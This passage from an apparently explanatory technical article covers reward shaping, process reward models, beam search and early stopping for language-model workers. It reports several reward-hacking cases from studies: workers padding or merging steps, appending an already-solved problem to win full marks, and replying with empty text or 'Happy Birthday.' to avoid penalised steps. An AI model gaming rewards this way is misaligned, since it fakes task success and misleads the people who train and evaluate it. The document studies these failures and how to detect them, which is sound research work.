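
| Worker | One attempt | Always 64 attempts | Number set by original scores | Number set by corrected scores |
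|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 (1) | 46.2 (41) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 (1) | 62.2 (23) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 (1) | 83.7 (15) |

The original scores were so high that the formula nearly always set the number of attempts to one. The corrected scores kept most of the benefit of 64 attempts with fewer attempts. On the competition problems, the formula still set an average of at least 58 attempts for every worker, so the corrected scores saved little there.

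### What to repeat after training

Training the worker changes both which states occur and what each state is worth. If the evaluator's scores serve as the reward, the worker will reach highly scored states more often, including those the evaluator overrates.

Yao and colleagues' tuned scores put the better run first in 72.9 percent of test pairs before training, but in only 60.9 percent of 21,938 pairs during training. The figures are not directly comparable, partly because of the shared runs in the earlier test, but the team notes that the worker's runs also drifted away from those used to build the criteria. Scores can stay useful during training, however. Nikulkov used a fixed scoring model throughout training to estimate the value of unfinished responses, and the worker did about as well as one trained with a value model that kept learning. The worker trained with the fixed model also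 moved less far from its starting point, which made the test easier.

After each substantial round of training, the engineer should collect fresh runs from the new worker and repeat the Brier, calibration and no-drift tests at every stage. New rollouts from the old saved states help locate a problem. If the scores are wrong on those states, the worker's chances from them have changed. If the scores are still right there but wrong on fresh states, the worker is now reaching states that the evaluator judges badly. The engineer should also refit any correction fitted to the old worker, along with the rule for how many attempts to make. The attempts that the evaluator ranks first need a separate test because of the optimizer's curse.

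## Turning scores into training rewards

Once an evaluator's scores have proved accurate when checked against finished work, an engineer can use them to train the worker. Reinforcement learning makes a step more likely when reward follows it, so the worker can learn about step 10 from a score given after it, even if the result only arrives at step 200. But the worker learns to maximise its total reward, and even accurate scores can reward the wrong behaviour when added together.

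### Paying the score itself

Giving a worker the evaluator's score as a reward after every step, plus 1 for success at the end, can reward stalling more than success. Suppose one worker passes through states scored 0.5 and 0.8 and then succeeds. Its total reward is 0.5 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.3. Another worker also gets from 0.5 to 0.8, but stays at 0.8 for ten steps and then fails. Its total reward is 0.5 + (10 × 0.8) = 8.5.

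The evaluator may have been right to score the state 0.8, because a worker that tried to finish from there might well succeed 80 percent of the time. But the rule rewards the worker for being in a promising state, so the worker does best by staying in one. With smaller rewards, the worker only has to stall for longer before stalling beats finishing. If each step's reward is a tenth of the score, the successful worker receives a total of 1.13, while a worker that stalls for twenty steps receives 1.65.

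Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that a system rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles, collecting the reward again and again without reaching the goal (recounted in Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

### Paying the change in the score

That failure motivated a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. They considered a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. In this setting it can be the evaluator's score. For a step from state s to state s′, the worker receives the following payment on top of the outcome reward:

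F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Finished work has a potential of zero, whether it succeeded or failed. This method is called potential-based shaping.

Suppose the starting state scores 0.2 and there is no discounting, so γ is 1. The successful worker receives 0.3 for moving from 0.2 to 0.5 and another 0.3 for reaching 0.8. At the end it loses 0.8, because the potential drops to zero, and gains 1 for the success, for a total of 0.8. The stalled worker also receives 0.3 twice, gets nothing for staying at 0.8, and loses 0.8 when it fails.

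| Reward rule | Worker that succeeds | Worker that stalls and fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome plus the score at every step | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| Outcome plus the change in score | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The last row is the first row minus the starting score of 0.2. To see why this always happens, write out the discounted payments for a run of three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

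Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The final potential is zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The worker can't change this amount, because it depends only on the starting state.

The evaluator's scores can therefore be badly wrong without changing which policy is best. Suppose a worker must choose between the designs behind attempts A and B, which succeed 30 and 70 percent of the time, and the evaluator ranks them backwards, scoring A at 0.90 and B at 0.10. If the score starts at 0.20, choosing A earns 0.70 at once, loses 0.90 at the end and gains 0.30 on average from the outcome, for a total of 0.10. Choosing B loses 0.10 at once, loses another 0.10 at the end and gains 0.70 on average from the outcome, for a total of 0.50. B's total is 0.40 higher, which equals the difference in success rates.

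The same argument applies to scores with an uncertainty penalty. In the earlier example, a worker could raise its penalised score by replacing C's design with a safer-looking one that was less likely to succeed. If the penalised score is used only as a potential, the worker gains 0.03 when it switches but loses that gain at the end. Its expected total reward falls by 0.15, the full drop in its chance of success.

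The theorem concerns the best policy, though, which training may never find. In the example with the scores reversed, choosing A brings an immediate 0.70, and the worker has to learn about a loss that may come hundreds of steps later. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of values, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of zero. Good scores therefore give the learner a head start, but it has to unlearn bad ones. Large neural networks are less predictable. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment in which adding a constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory the constant should not change the best policy.

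### Ways to lose the guarantee

Many rewards resemble potential-based shaping but lack one of its parts. The most common is the milestone bonus. Suppose a worker earns 1 for completing a repair and a bonus of 0.20 for finding the source of the fault. One method always finds the source and completes the repair 60 percent of the time, while another skips the search and succeeds 70 percent of the time. With the bonus, the first method earns an average of 0.80 and the second 0.70, so the worker learns the worse method. Taking the 0.20 back at the end would restore the right order while still rewarding the worker early for finding the source.

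Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied shaping rewards without any such correction, which a language model wrote as short programs. They point out that a one-time bonus can't accumulate endlessly but can still change which behaviour earns the most reward, and that a bonus at every step can favour longer runs. In tests on small grid-world games, a worker without shaping reached the goal 99.8 percent of the time in one easy game and 64.4 percent in another. With the model's first attempt at a shaping reward, success averaged 85.3 and 38.2 percent, though the results varied a lot between runs.

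When success is very rare, a reward without a guarantee may still be far better than none. In a larger version of the first game, the worker succeeded only 2.3 percent of the time without shaping. Success rose to 97.6 percent after the language model revised its reward in up to three rounds, using results from short trial runs.

Normalising each step separately also breaks the cancellation. Training programs often rescale rewards to keep updates stable. Suppose a failed run has rewards of +0.3, +0.3 and −0.8, and the program divides them by the typical spread of rewards at each step, say 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. They become 3, 1 and −2, and the total changes from −0.2 to +2. A run whose score stays at 0.2 until it fails also had a total of −0.2, but rescaling changes it to −0.5. The worker therefore gets more reward for passing through highly scored states before it fails. Dividing every reward,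 including the one for the outcome, by the same fixed number would not cause this problem.

It is also easy to forget the zero at the end, especially when a trained model supplies the potential and happily scores finished work too. Suppose one approach ends in polished work that scores 0.95 but succeeds only 40 percent of the time, while another ends in work that scores 0.50 and succeeds 70 percent of the time. If the worker keeps its last score, the totals from a start of 0.20 are 1.15 and 1.00, and polish wins. With the final zero they are 0.20 and 0.50. Bahrpeyma notes that a learned potential won't satisfy this condition by itself, so the engineer has to impose it. (Runs cut off by a time limit need separate treatment, because the work has not really ended.)

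Retraining the evaluator can also distort the rewards. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can safely change during training if the program uses the same version of a state's score when the worker enters that state and when it leaves. Suppose retraining raises B's score from 0.70 to 0.90. If the program credits the worker with 0.90 for reaching B but deducts the old 0.70 when it leaves, the worker receives an extra 0.20 of reward. This can easily happen when a program stores old runs and recalculates only some of their scores.

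### Progress under a different worker

If Φ estimates the chance of success and there is no discounting, the reward for a step is its progress. In October 2024, Setlur and colleagues argued for rewarding progress. At that time, process reward models trained on automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2 percent over outcome rewards.

Their argument begins with a search that can keep only two unfinished solutions. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong state, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker state. For illustration, the first might lower it from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second might raise it from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that ranks steps by the resulting chance of success keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one, because that chance depends on both the quality of the step and the promise of the state before it.

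If the search had to stop there and hand one solution to the worker, 0.55 would still be the better bet. Progress is useful for exploration, while there is time to build on a good step. Setlur and colleagues therefore use both, and give each step the following effective reward:

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

The first term is the worker's own chance of success after taking step a in state s. The second term, weighted by α, is the progress that the step makes for another policy, μ, called the prover.

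The prover has to differ from the worker. Suppose the worker is equally likely to take either of two steps, and succeeds 80 percent of the time after the first and 60 percent after the second. Training changes a step's probability according to how its reward compares with the average for that state, here 0.70, so outcome rewards push the first step up by 0.10 and the second down by 0.10. The worker's own progress on the two steps is also +0.10 and −0.10. With α at 1, adding that progress to the reward doubles both pushes without changing their direction, as a higher learning rate would.

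This holds on average and when the values are exact. A real training run relies on a few noisy results, so estimates of the worker's own progress could still make its updates more reliable. Setlur and colleagues mention concurrent work that used the estimates this way, but argue from their theory and a toy problem that a suitable prover helps much more.

A very strong prover is no use, because it can succeed from almost anywhere. One way to build provers of different strengths is to let the worker make K attempts and count a success if any of them succeeds:

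Q^μ = 1 − (1 − Q^π)^K

Suppose the worker succeeds 30 percent of the time after one step and 20 percent after another. With K at 4, the prover succeeds 76 and 59 percent of the time, so the gap widens from 10 to 17 percentage points. With K at 32, both rates exceed 99.9 percent and the gap nearly vanishes. The gap is also small with a very weak prover, because it fails whichever step the worker takes.

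In their toy problem, a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five symbols. It reached perfect accuracy within 350 rounds with a moderately strong prover, but made no progress with outcome rewards alone. Only provers within a limited range of strength helped. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement from one update. The bound rises when the prover's progress varies more across the steps the worker might take, and falls when the prover's and the worker's assessments of those steps differ greatly. It doesn't depend directly on the prover's strength, so a weak prover can help a stronger worker.

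The condition about disagreement matters because this reward isn't potential-based shaping, despite the resemblance. It credits each step only with the progress made at that step. If a step also received credit for all the progress that followed, the changes would cancel as before, and on average the choice of prover would make no difference. (Judging a step by where it is expected to lead also has something in common with foresight approval, which a later section takes up.)

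Because the method looks at one step at a time, the prover can influence training, but it can also mislead the worker. Suppose the prover is the strong finisher from the earlier example, which did slightly better from attempt A than from B. A has an advantage of 0.05α in measured progress and a disadvantage of 0.40 in the original worker's chances, so the worker would learn to prefer A only if α were above 8. A moderate α therefore limits the damage here, but the method doesn't rule it out.

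For the main experiments, the team trained models to predict a prover's progress on mathematics problems, then used those predictions as rewards to train Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 11 and 15 percent over the starting models, more than 7 percent better than with outcome rewards alone. The new method matched outcome rewards with about a sixth as much training data. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both workers, even though each worker overtook it within a few updates. When the team used the same kind of reward to guide a search, accuracy was more than 8 percent higher than when an outcome model picked among finished solutions.

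They also tried rewarding each step for the prover's success rate after it, instead of for the change in that rate. The worker learned to begin every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover succeeds about as often after this step as before it, so the step earned a high reward without making progress. Better solutions would have earned more, but the worker repeatedly got stuck on this one across runs.

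### A later test of level against change

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the two in a different setting, with a worker that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They interrupt the worker to make it answer just before it uses this tool and again after it has considered the result. A program scores each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The tool call's reward is the second score minus the first, so it is +2 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and −2 for the reverse.

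Training on the difference between the two scores led to an average accuracy of 72.0 percent on five sets of questions, compared with 67.5 percent for training on their sum. Training on the sum produced the fastest gains early on, but then stalled and finished below ordinary training on the final answer. Feng and colleagues explain that the worker can raise both scores by writing its conclusion early in its reasoning, before the interruption. This doubles its reward under the sum but cancels out in the difference.

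The experiment supports Setlur and colleagues' view that rewards should be based on the change in a score rather than its level, but it doesn't test their claim about provers. Rewarding the change also has a weakness. A worker that already knows the answer could withhold it until after the tool call and earn 2 for a fake improvement. Full potential-based shaping would penalize the worker for appearing not to know the answer before the call. The trained worker used its tool less often, which suggests that it didn't learn this trick, at least not on a large scale.

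### Sums, minimums and empty answers

Most engineers have a step checker, not forecasts for a chosen prover. The standard way to train on the checker's scores is to credit each step with the sum of the scores from that step onward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a checker on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and found that training on this sum quickly ruined the worker.

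In their example, a solution has three steps of preliminary thinking and six of actual working, some of them wrong. The checker correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. But the thinking steps scored well, with sums of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps had negative sums. Training therefore made thinking more likely and working less likely, until the worker only thought about problems and never solved them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

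Their method, PURE, uses the minimum score instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5, the sum is 2.2 but the minimum is −0.5. Ten more steps at 0.9 would add 9 to the sum without changing the minimum. In practice, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), which for a small T gives the worst step nearly all the weight.

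Taking the minimum score makes sense for a step checker, because one wrong step can invalidate a solution. It would be a poor rule for forecasts, because an attempt that starts with a 0.20 chance of success and then succeeds would still score no higher than 0.20, however well the worker recovered.

With the minimum, the same model averaged 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 it reached when trained on verified final answers, and it did so in roughly 30 percent as many training steps. These figures come from the best version saved during each run, which matters because the minimum only delayed the hacking. At training step 270, the worker began replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or not at all. The checker scores each step before seeing what follows, and a polite phrase contains no mistake. Using the minimum prevents the worker from raising its score by padding, but the worker can still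 raise it by leaving out every step that might be wrong.

Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3. The mixture scored higher than verified answers alone, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the five tests, but the mixture also had the best average with two other starting models. Training on the sum collapsed just as early with verified answers added.

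A third hack came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average step score at every step, solutions with more steps lost more. With a baseline of 0.2 per step, a two-step solution with a total score of 1.0 drops to 0.6, while a ten-step solution with the same total drops to −1.0. The worker learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which left the checker no separate steps to check.

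### Inflated, merged and borrowed steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found similar problems with a checker that writes out its reasons before judging each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was 0.4 times the share of correct steps, plus 0.6 if the verdict was favourable. A rejected solution with one wrong step in five earns 0.32. Splitting its easy parts into more steps, so that only one in twenty is wrong, raises this to 0.38. Their worker learned to do this in training. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions spread over several steps.

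Another reward had the opposite effect, and the worker merged its whole solution into one step. This reward gave each correct step in a K-step solution 1/K, then subtracted the average over all steps from all solutions. If one perfect solution has one step and another has ten, the average over their eleven steps is 0.18. The single step then scores 0.82, while the ten steps score a total of -0.82.

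Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive for both. If an edit raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8, the worker receives a total reward of 0.6 whether it makes the edit in one step or in 39.

Shaping would not have helped with the team's worst case, because it preserves whatever the outcome reward favours, and here the reward for the finished work was itself wrong. With no rules on answer format, the worker attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could already solve. The checker judged the appended problem and awarded full marks. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. The team stopped this hack by requiring exactly one marked answer with nothing after it.

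In the most successful of their main results, the checker examined every step, but the model being trained received a reward based only on the final verdict. It averaged 47.4 percent across six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9 percent for training on known answers. On three of those tests, one step-based reward did better, at 44.0 percent against 41.1 for the verdict alone. This method gave credit only to correct steps in accepted solutions and penalised only incorrect steps in rejected ones. It too led to ever longer solutions unless the team added a penalty for extra steps.

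An engineer can catch many of these failures by tracking real success separately from the reward. When PURE's worker began sending empty replies, the process reward rose while the share of verified answers dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues built a similar automatic check that warns when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 0.2. It gave false alarms in some games, so they treat a warning as a reason to inspect the runs, not as proof of hacking. Engineers also need to check often. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct first appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365.

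## Choosing which unfinished attempts to continue

An engineer can also use an evaluator's scores without training the worker, by devoting more computation to the attempts that look most promising. The standard procedure is **beam search**. The worker writes several possible next steps, and the evaluator scores each resulting unfinished attempt. A program keeps the few with the highest scores and deletes the rest (called pruning), and the worker extends those that remain. This repeats until the attempts are finished.

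Suppose there is room for 16 attempts at a time and the program keeps 4. The worker then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again. A program that kept only one attempt would be running a greedy search, which follows the highest score at every step. If it kept all 16 and gave each a single continuation, it would delete nothing until the end and then choose the best of 16 finished answers. The main difference between beam search and choosing among finished answers is therefore how early the scores start to matter. (Including progress in the score, as Setlur and colleagues do, changes the ranking but not the procedure.)

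Early stopping works on one run at a time. After each step, a program checks the forecast chance of success and ends the run if it is too low. This suits agents because it doesn't require copying a half-changed database or website.

### One overrated dead end

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how beam search fails. An unfinished solution is viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. In the paper's model, the evaluator's score is the true value plus a bias and a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. A greedy search fails when any dead end scores higher than every viable solution.

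Their theorem gives a minimum for the chance of this. Imagine a cutoff score. If every viable attempt scores below it and at least one dead end scores above it, the search must pick a dead end. With n viable attempts and m dead ends, this leads to:

chance of picking a dead end ≥ Φ(a)^n × [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)^m]

Φ(a) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below a. Γ is the largest lead that any viable attempt has over any dead end before random errors are added, and a sets the cutoff. The first factor accounts for every viable attempt scoring below the cutoff, and the second accounts for at least one dead end scoring above it by luck. The inequality holds for any a, so the a that maximizes the right-hand side gives the strongest lower bound.

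Suppose, as a simple case, that one viable attempt's true score is higher than every dead end's by two standard deviations of the scoring error. A dead end will still score higher than it 8 percent of the time if there is one dead end, 29 percent if there are 7, and 52 percent if there are 31. This is the optimizer's curse again, but now each selection also determines what the worker does next.

But a larger pool helps if the worker produces viable steps often enough. If 4 of the 32 attempts are viable instead of 1, the chance of picking a dead end falls to 12 percent. Larger pools are most dangerous on hard problems, where the worker rarely produces viable steps.

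The risk also compounds over the steps of a solution, because the program can't recover an attempt it has deleted. If each step has a 2 percent risk of losing every viable attempt, the search has a 55 percent chance of keeping at least one through 30 steps. With a 5 percent risk per step, that chance is 21 percent.

The definition of "viable" limits how widely the theorem applies. A worker that notices its mistakes and starts over could rescue almost any attempt, so few states would be dead ends. The analysis therefore fits best where mistakes are hard to undo.

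An earlier experiment suggests that search does lose good attempts this way. Yu, Li and Wang (*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025) compared beam search with independent attempts by 7-billion-parameter models. They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was right. On grade-school problems, search guided by a process reward model scored more than 20 percentage points higher than independent attempts when each method produced one solution, but about 5 points lower when each produced 32. On harder problems, it scored nearly 30 points lower. This measure favours independent attempts, because solutions from the same beam often share their early steps.

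Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used a model to predict eventual success. In 77 to 89 percent of them, the program had deleted every viable attempt at some step. But they counted an attempt as viable if even one of its rollouts succeeded, out of 4 or 16 depending on the problem set. Like the hard labels described earlier, this test can pass attempts that would rarely succeed, so some of the deletions were probably reasonable. Choosing attempts at random, but favoring those with higher scores, kept a viable one more often in every setting they tried.

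### What a wider beam can fix

The more attempts a program keeps, the more scoring errors have to coincide before the search fails. In the example with one viable attempt and 31 dead ends, a program that keeps four attempts loses the viable one only if at least four dead ends outscore it. It loses the viable attempt 22 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent if it keeps only one. Joo and Klabjan prove a similar result for any beam width, and note that the remaining risk still compounds over the steps.

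The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the evaluator overrates a mistaken approach, it will probably overrate every attempt that uses it, and these can fill all four places together. Joo and Klabjan therefore choose the whole set of attempts at once, using the following score:

sum of the scores − B × √(sum of the similarities)

The second sum runs over every ordered pair of attempts in the set, including each attempt paired with itself. Similarity is 1 for identical attempts and close to 0 for very different ones, and B reflects how wrong the evaluator might be. Suppose two nearly identical attempts score 0.80 and 0.78, and an unrelated one scores 0.70. With B at 0.2, the similar pair scores 1.58 − 0.2 × √4 = 1.18. The first attempt and the unrelated one score 1.50 − 0.2 × √2 = 1.22, so the program keeps those two. If similar attempts have similar errors, the amount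 subtracted is the largest total error the set could have for a given B. Unlike the uncertainty penalties described earlier, this penalty is larger when an attempt duplicates others in the set, not when it is unusual.

Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small workers, four sets of mathematics problems and two budgets, for 16 comparisons. In nine of them, ordinary beam search did worse than choosing the best finished answer; it did better in five and the same in two. The new method did better than choosing the best finished answer in 11 comparisons and never did worse. They report an average improvement over ordinary beam search of 17 to 35 percent, but that comes largely from two sets of 30 competition problems on which the workers solved very few. On a set of 500 problems, the gain was between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points.

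### The same judges on finished and partial answers

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended questions in science and medicine. A program can't check these answers as it can in mathematics, so a language model has to judge them against a rubric. The study used two workers, two judges and 200 questions from each field, and a third, stronger model graded the final answers.

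When the judges chose among finished answers, the result beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 with 4 answers to choose from, and 17.2 points with 40.

For beam search, the worker wrote one line at a time. The judges estimated the probability that each partial answer would become a complete, high-quality one if the same worker continued. Each pair of scores in the table lists the result with the smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, first and the result with the larger judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, second.

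| Worker and field | Single answer | Write 4, keep 1 | Write 8, keep 2 | Write 20, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 37.6, 41.5 | 40.2, 44.7 | 46.3, 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 40.5, 45.7 | 45.4, 49.1 | 51.0, 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 30.7, 38.1 | 36.4, 46.4 | 44.9, 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 46.4, 53.0 | 55.6, 61.9 | 60.4, 66.0 |

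Beam search beat a single answer in 17 of 24 comparisons. Six of the seven losses came from Llama-3.1-8B on the RaR-Science questions, where search lowered scores at every budget. With the smallest budget, beam search averaged 0.9 points worse than a single answer across the eight combinations of worker, field and judge. Choosing among four finished answers gained 7.8 points, so the same judges were much more useful for scoring finished answers than unfinished ones.

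This doesn't show that the judges' forecasts were bad, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare the partial scores with how those answers turned out. The smallest budget also keeps only one attempt, so the search can't recover from one wrong choice. And the search stopped after 30 lines, so it may have cut off long answers that the worker would have finished on its own. An engineer would need to remove the line limit and check the forecasts against rollouts to know which of these hurt the results.

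The gains also warrant some caution because the judges could see the final grader's rubric. Someone choosing among answers to a new question will often have no such rubric.

### Stopping runs that look doomed

A program that stops runs early can end a run that would have succeeded or continue one that will fail. *BAGEN* (2026) calls these errors a false abort and a false continue. It tested a rule that ends an agent's run as soon as the agent predicts that it can't finish. The rule saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That may be a good trade if the saved tokens are used for new attempts.

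When a program checks a run repeatedly, each check may stop a run that would have succeeded, and these mistakes add up. If each of five checks keeps 98 percent of the runs that would succeed, and the mistakes are independent, only about 90 percent remain after all five. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets one target for the share of eventual successes that must pass every check, and divides the permitted losses among the checks. With a target of 90 percent, this method saved 1.5 to 8.8 times more computation than the best single check. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) similarly limits the share of would-be successful coding runs that its monitor may stop. The monitor also waits until a run has used a minimum share of its steps, because the opening steps are too noisy to judge.

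Early stopping can also reduce the compute needed for training. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes Precog-RM, a predictor that compares an unfinished run with finished runs of the same task. A small network turns the agent's actions and the responses to them into a point. The predicted chance of success depends on whether this point is closer to the average successful run or the average failed one. If the predicted chance of success or failure passes a threshold, the program stops the run and uses the predicted outcome as the run's reward.

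One experiment used Precog-RM to train a worker with 8 billion parameters on customer-service tasks for an online shop. The worker solved 20.8 percent of the test tasks before training and 35.0 percent after ordinary training. One version with Precog-RM used 47.3 percent less computation than ordinary training and reached 31.9 percent, which is 78 percent of the improvement. A more aggressive version saved 63.0 percent of the computation but kept only 53 percent of the improvement. The most cautious version saved 10.1 percent of the computation and reached 35.6 percent.

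Gill and colleagues call the 31.9 comparable to ordinary training because it is within one standard deviation of the ordinary result. With only three training runs per version, that is weak evidence of no loss, and five of the six versions they tried scored below 35.0. The 47.3 percent also excludes the 16 reference runs collected beforehand for each task.

### What happens to slow starters

Some runs look bad early and succeed later. Attempt B might be one of them, since its worker has written little code but may have spent most of its time reading files. However, Yao and colleagues list repeated browsing among the signs that a run will fail.

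Ending such a run loses one success if the score only guides a search. In training, it also teaches the worker that its approach succeeds less often than it does. Suppose a worker can start writing code at once and succeed 50 percent of the time, or investigate first and succeed 70 percent of the time. If the predictor stops 40 percent of the successful investigations and records them as failures, investigating scores an average of 0.42, so the worker learns to skip it.

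Gill and colleagues checked their predictor for bias by replaying it on finished training runs. At a threshold of 0.8, the predicted rewards were too low by 0.04 on average, but the error could be much larger for runs that start slowly without changing the average much. The predictor could stop a run after a single step, and it was also overconfident. In a separate test on customer-service tasks it hadn't seen, the runs it stopped at a threshold of 0.9 ended as predicted only 84 percent of the time.

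This mistake may be hard to detect because the predictor adds only finished runs to its references. Some versions, including the most cautious one but not the one that saved 47.3 percent, let 4 of every 16 runs finish regardless of the forecast. Those runs provide true rewards and new references.

Other studies have found signs of the same problem but have not established how large it is. *TAILROLL* (2026), which cuts off the slowest runs in training, reports a fall in reward consistent with losing long but useful runs, though it did not isolate the cause. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), found only one early-stopping method whose developers had measured the risk to runs that would have succeeded, which they put at 2.7 percent. The survey describes early stopping as less suitable for agent tasks, where a late action may decide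 the result.

### Why an uncertain attempt can be worth trying

An uncertainty penalty ranked attempt B above C, although C had the higher mean forecast. Whether that ranking is sensible depends on how many tries the evaluator has. Suppose each attempt's true chance of success is equally likely to be either of its two estimates, which are 0.95 and 0.55 for C and 0.75 and 0.65 for B. The evaluator can return to the saved states, and tests show whether a repair works.

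| Tries allowed | Plan | Chance of a working repair |
|---|---|---|
| One | Finish B | 0.700 |
| One | Finish C | 0.750 |
| Two | Try B twice | 0.908 |
| Two | Try C twice | 0.898 |
| Two | Try C, then B if C fails | 0.925 |

With two tries, the best plan uses both attempts. An evaluator that always subtracts one standard deviation would try B, see it fail and try B again, because one failure hardly changes its view of B. An evaluator that adds one standard deviation would start with C at 0.95. If C failed, its upper estimate would drop to 0.71, below B's 0.75, and the evaluator would switch. (How many tries to allow is a separate calculation, which needs calibrated scores.)

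Choosing by the mean would also lead to C and then B, so this example is stronger evidence against pessimism than for optimism. Optimism has an advantage over the mean when the evaluator can drop an attempt before finishing it. Suppose there is enough computation to finish only one repair, but an early test that takes little computation would reveal C's true chance of success. The evaluator can start C, finish it if the chance is 0.95, and return to B otherwise. This succeeds 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 82.5 percent of the time. C's lower figure doesn't appear in the calculation because the evaluator drops C whenever it applies. So C would still be worth testing first if its chance were equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05, even though the mean would be only 0.50.

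Upper-confidence rules apply this idea to a search with many tries. A common form is:

score = average result so far + c × √(log N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried this option, N is the total number of tries across all options, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose the program has tried option B 16 times with an average of 0.70, and option C 4 times with an average of 0.50. With c at 0.5, B scores 0.92 and C scores 0.93, so the program tries C again. If that try fails, C's average drops to 0.40 and its score to 0.79, and the program returns to B.

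*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) used a rule like this to write programs with proofs that they are correct. A language model proposed each piece, and a verifier, an ordinary program that checks such proofs, checked the partial program. If the verifier rejected it, no continuation could succeed, so the search discarded that piece. If the verifier accepted it, the search gave it the highest possible value, even though it might still fail later. The model could also propose a new alternative at any earlier point, so the search never depended on the first few proposals. On 15 problems, with a budget of 5,000 tokens, the method's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of repeatedly writing whole programs.

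The optimism did little harm there because the verifier caught every error it could already check, and each later failure lowered the score of the path that led to it. Beam search with a learned evaluator also favours attempts that may be overrated, but it can't go back when they turn out badly. Exact checks can remove some dead ends before the learned evaluator scores anything, as in *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), which discards scientific reasoning steps that fail a symbolic check. To recover from the dead ends these checks miss, the program can save the attempts it drops and return to them if the ones it kept start to fail.

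## Scoring long agent runs and work cut off early

A search program can save a partial proof and return to it later, but an agent's run may include actions that nobody can undo. The agent's environment can also be unpredictable, so the same action from the same state can have different results.

Many of an agent's steps are also neither right nor wrong. *AgentPRM* describes an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and then presses the back button. The click was a poor choice but did little harm, whereas a wrong line in a proof can invalidate every later step that depends on it. On one recent set of desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 109 steps per task, far too many to run rollouts from each one. Evaluators of long runs therefore mostly work from a single record of each run.

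### Four questions about each step

Those desktop tasks come from *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The agent sees screenshots of a Linux computer and clicks or types. An older benchmark, OSWorld, checks only the files the agent leaves at the end, so an agent that fails at the first step and one that fails at the ninth both get zero. *OSWorld-Pro* divides each of its 305 tasks into subgoals, 9.2 on average. A language model proposed the subgoals, and people corrected them and left out tasks whose subgoals did not depend on one another.

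Annotators then went through recorded runs and labeled every step. They identified which subgoal the step targeted and whether that subgoal was feasible. If it was, they also judged whether the step advanced it and whether the step completed it. In one task, the first subgoal is to create a spreadsheet in a folder called "server". Opening a file window to look for the folder advances that subgoal without completing it. A subgoal is infeasible if, say, it requires a menu option that doesn't exist. Labeling took 5 to 20 hours per task and produced 67,264 labels. According to these labels, only 59.8 percent of steps advanced a subgoal.

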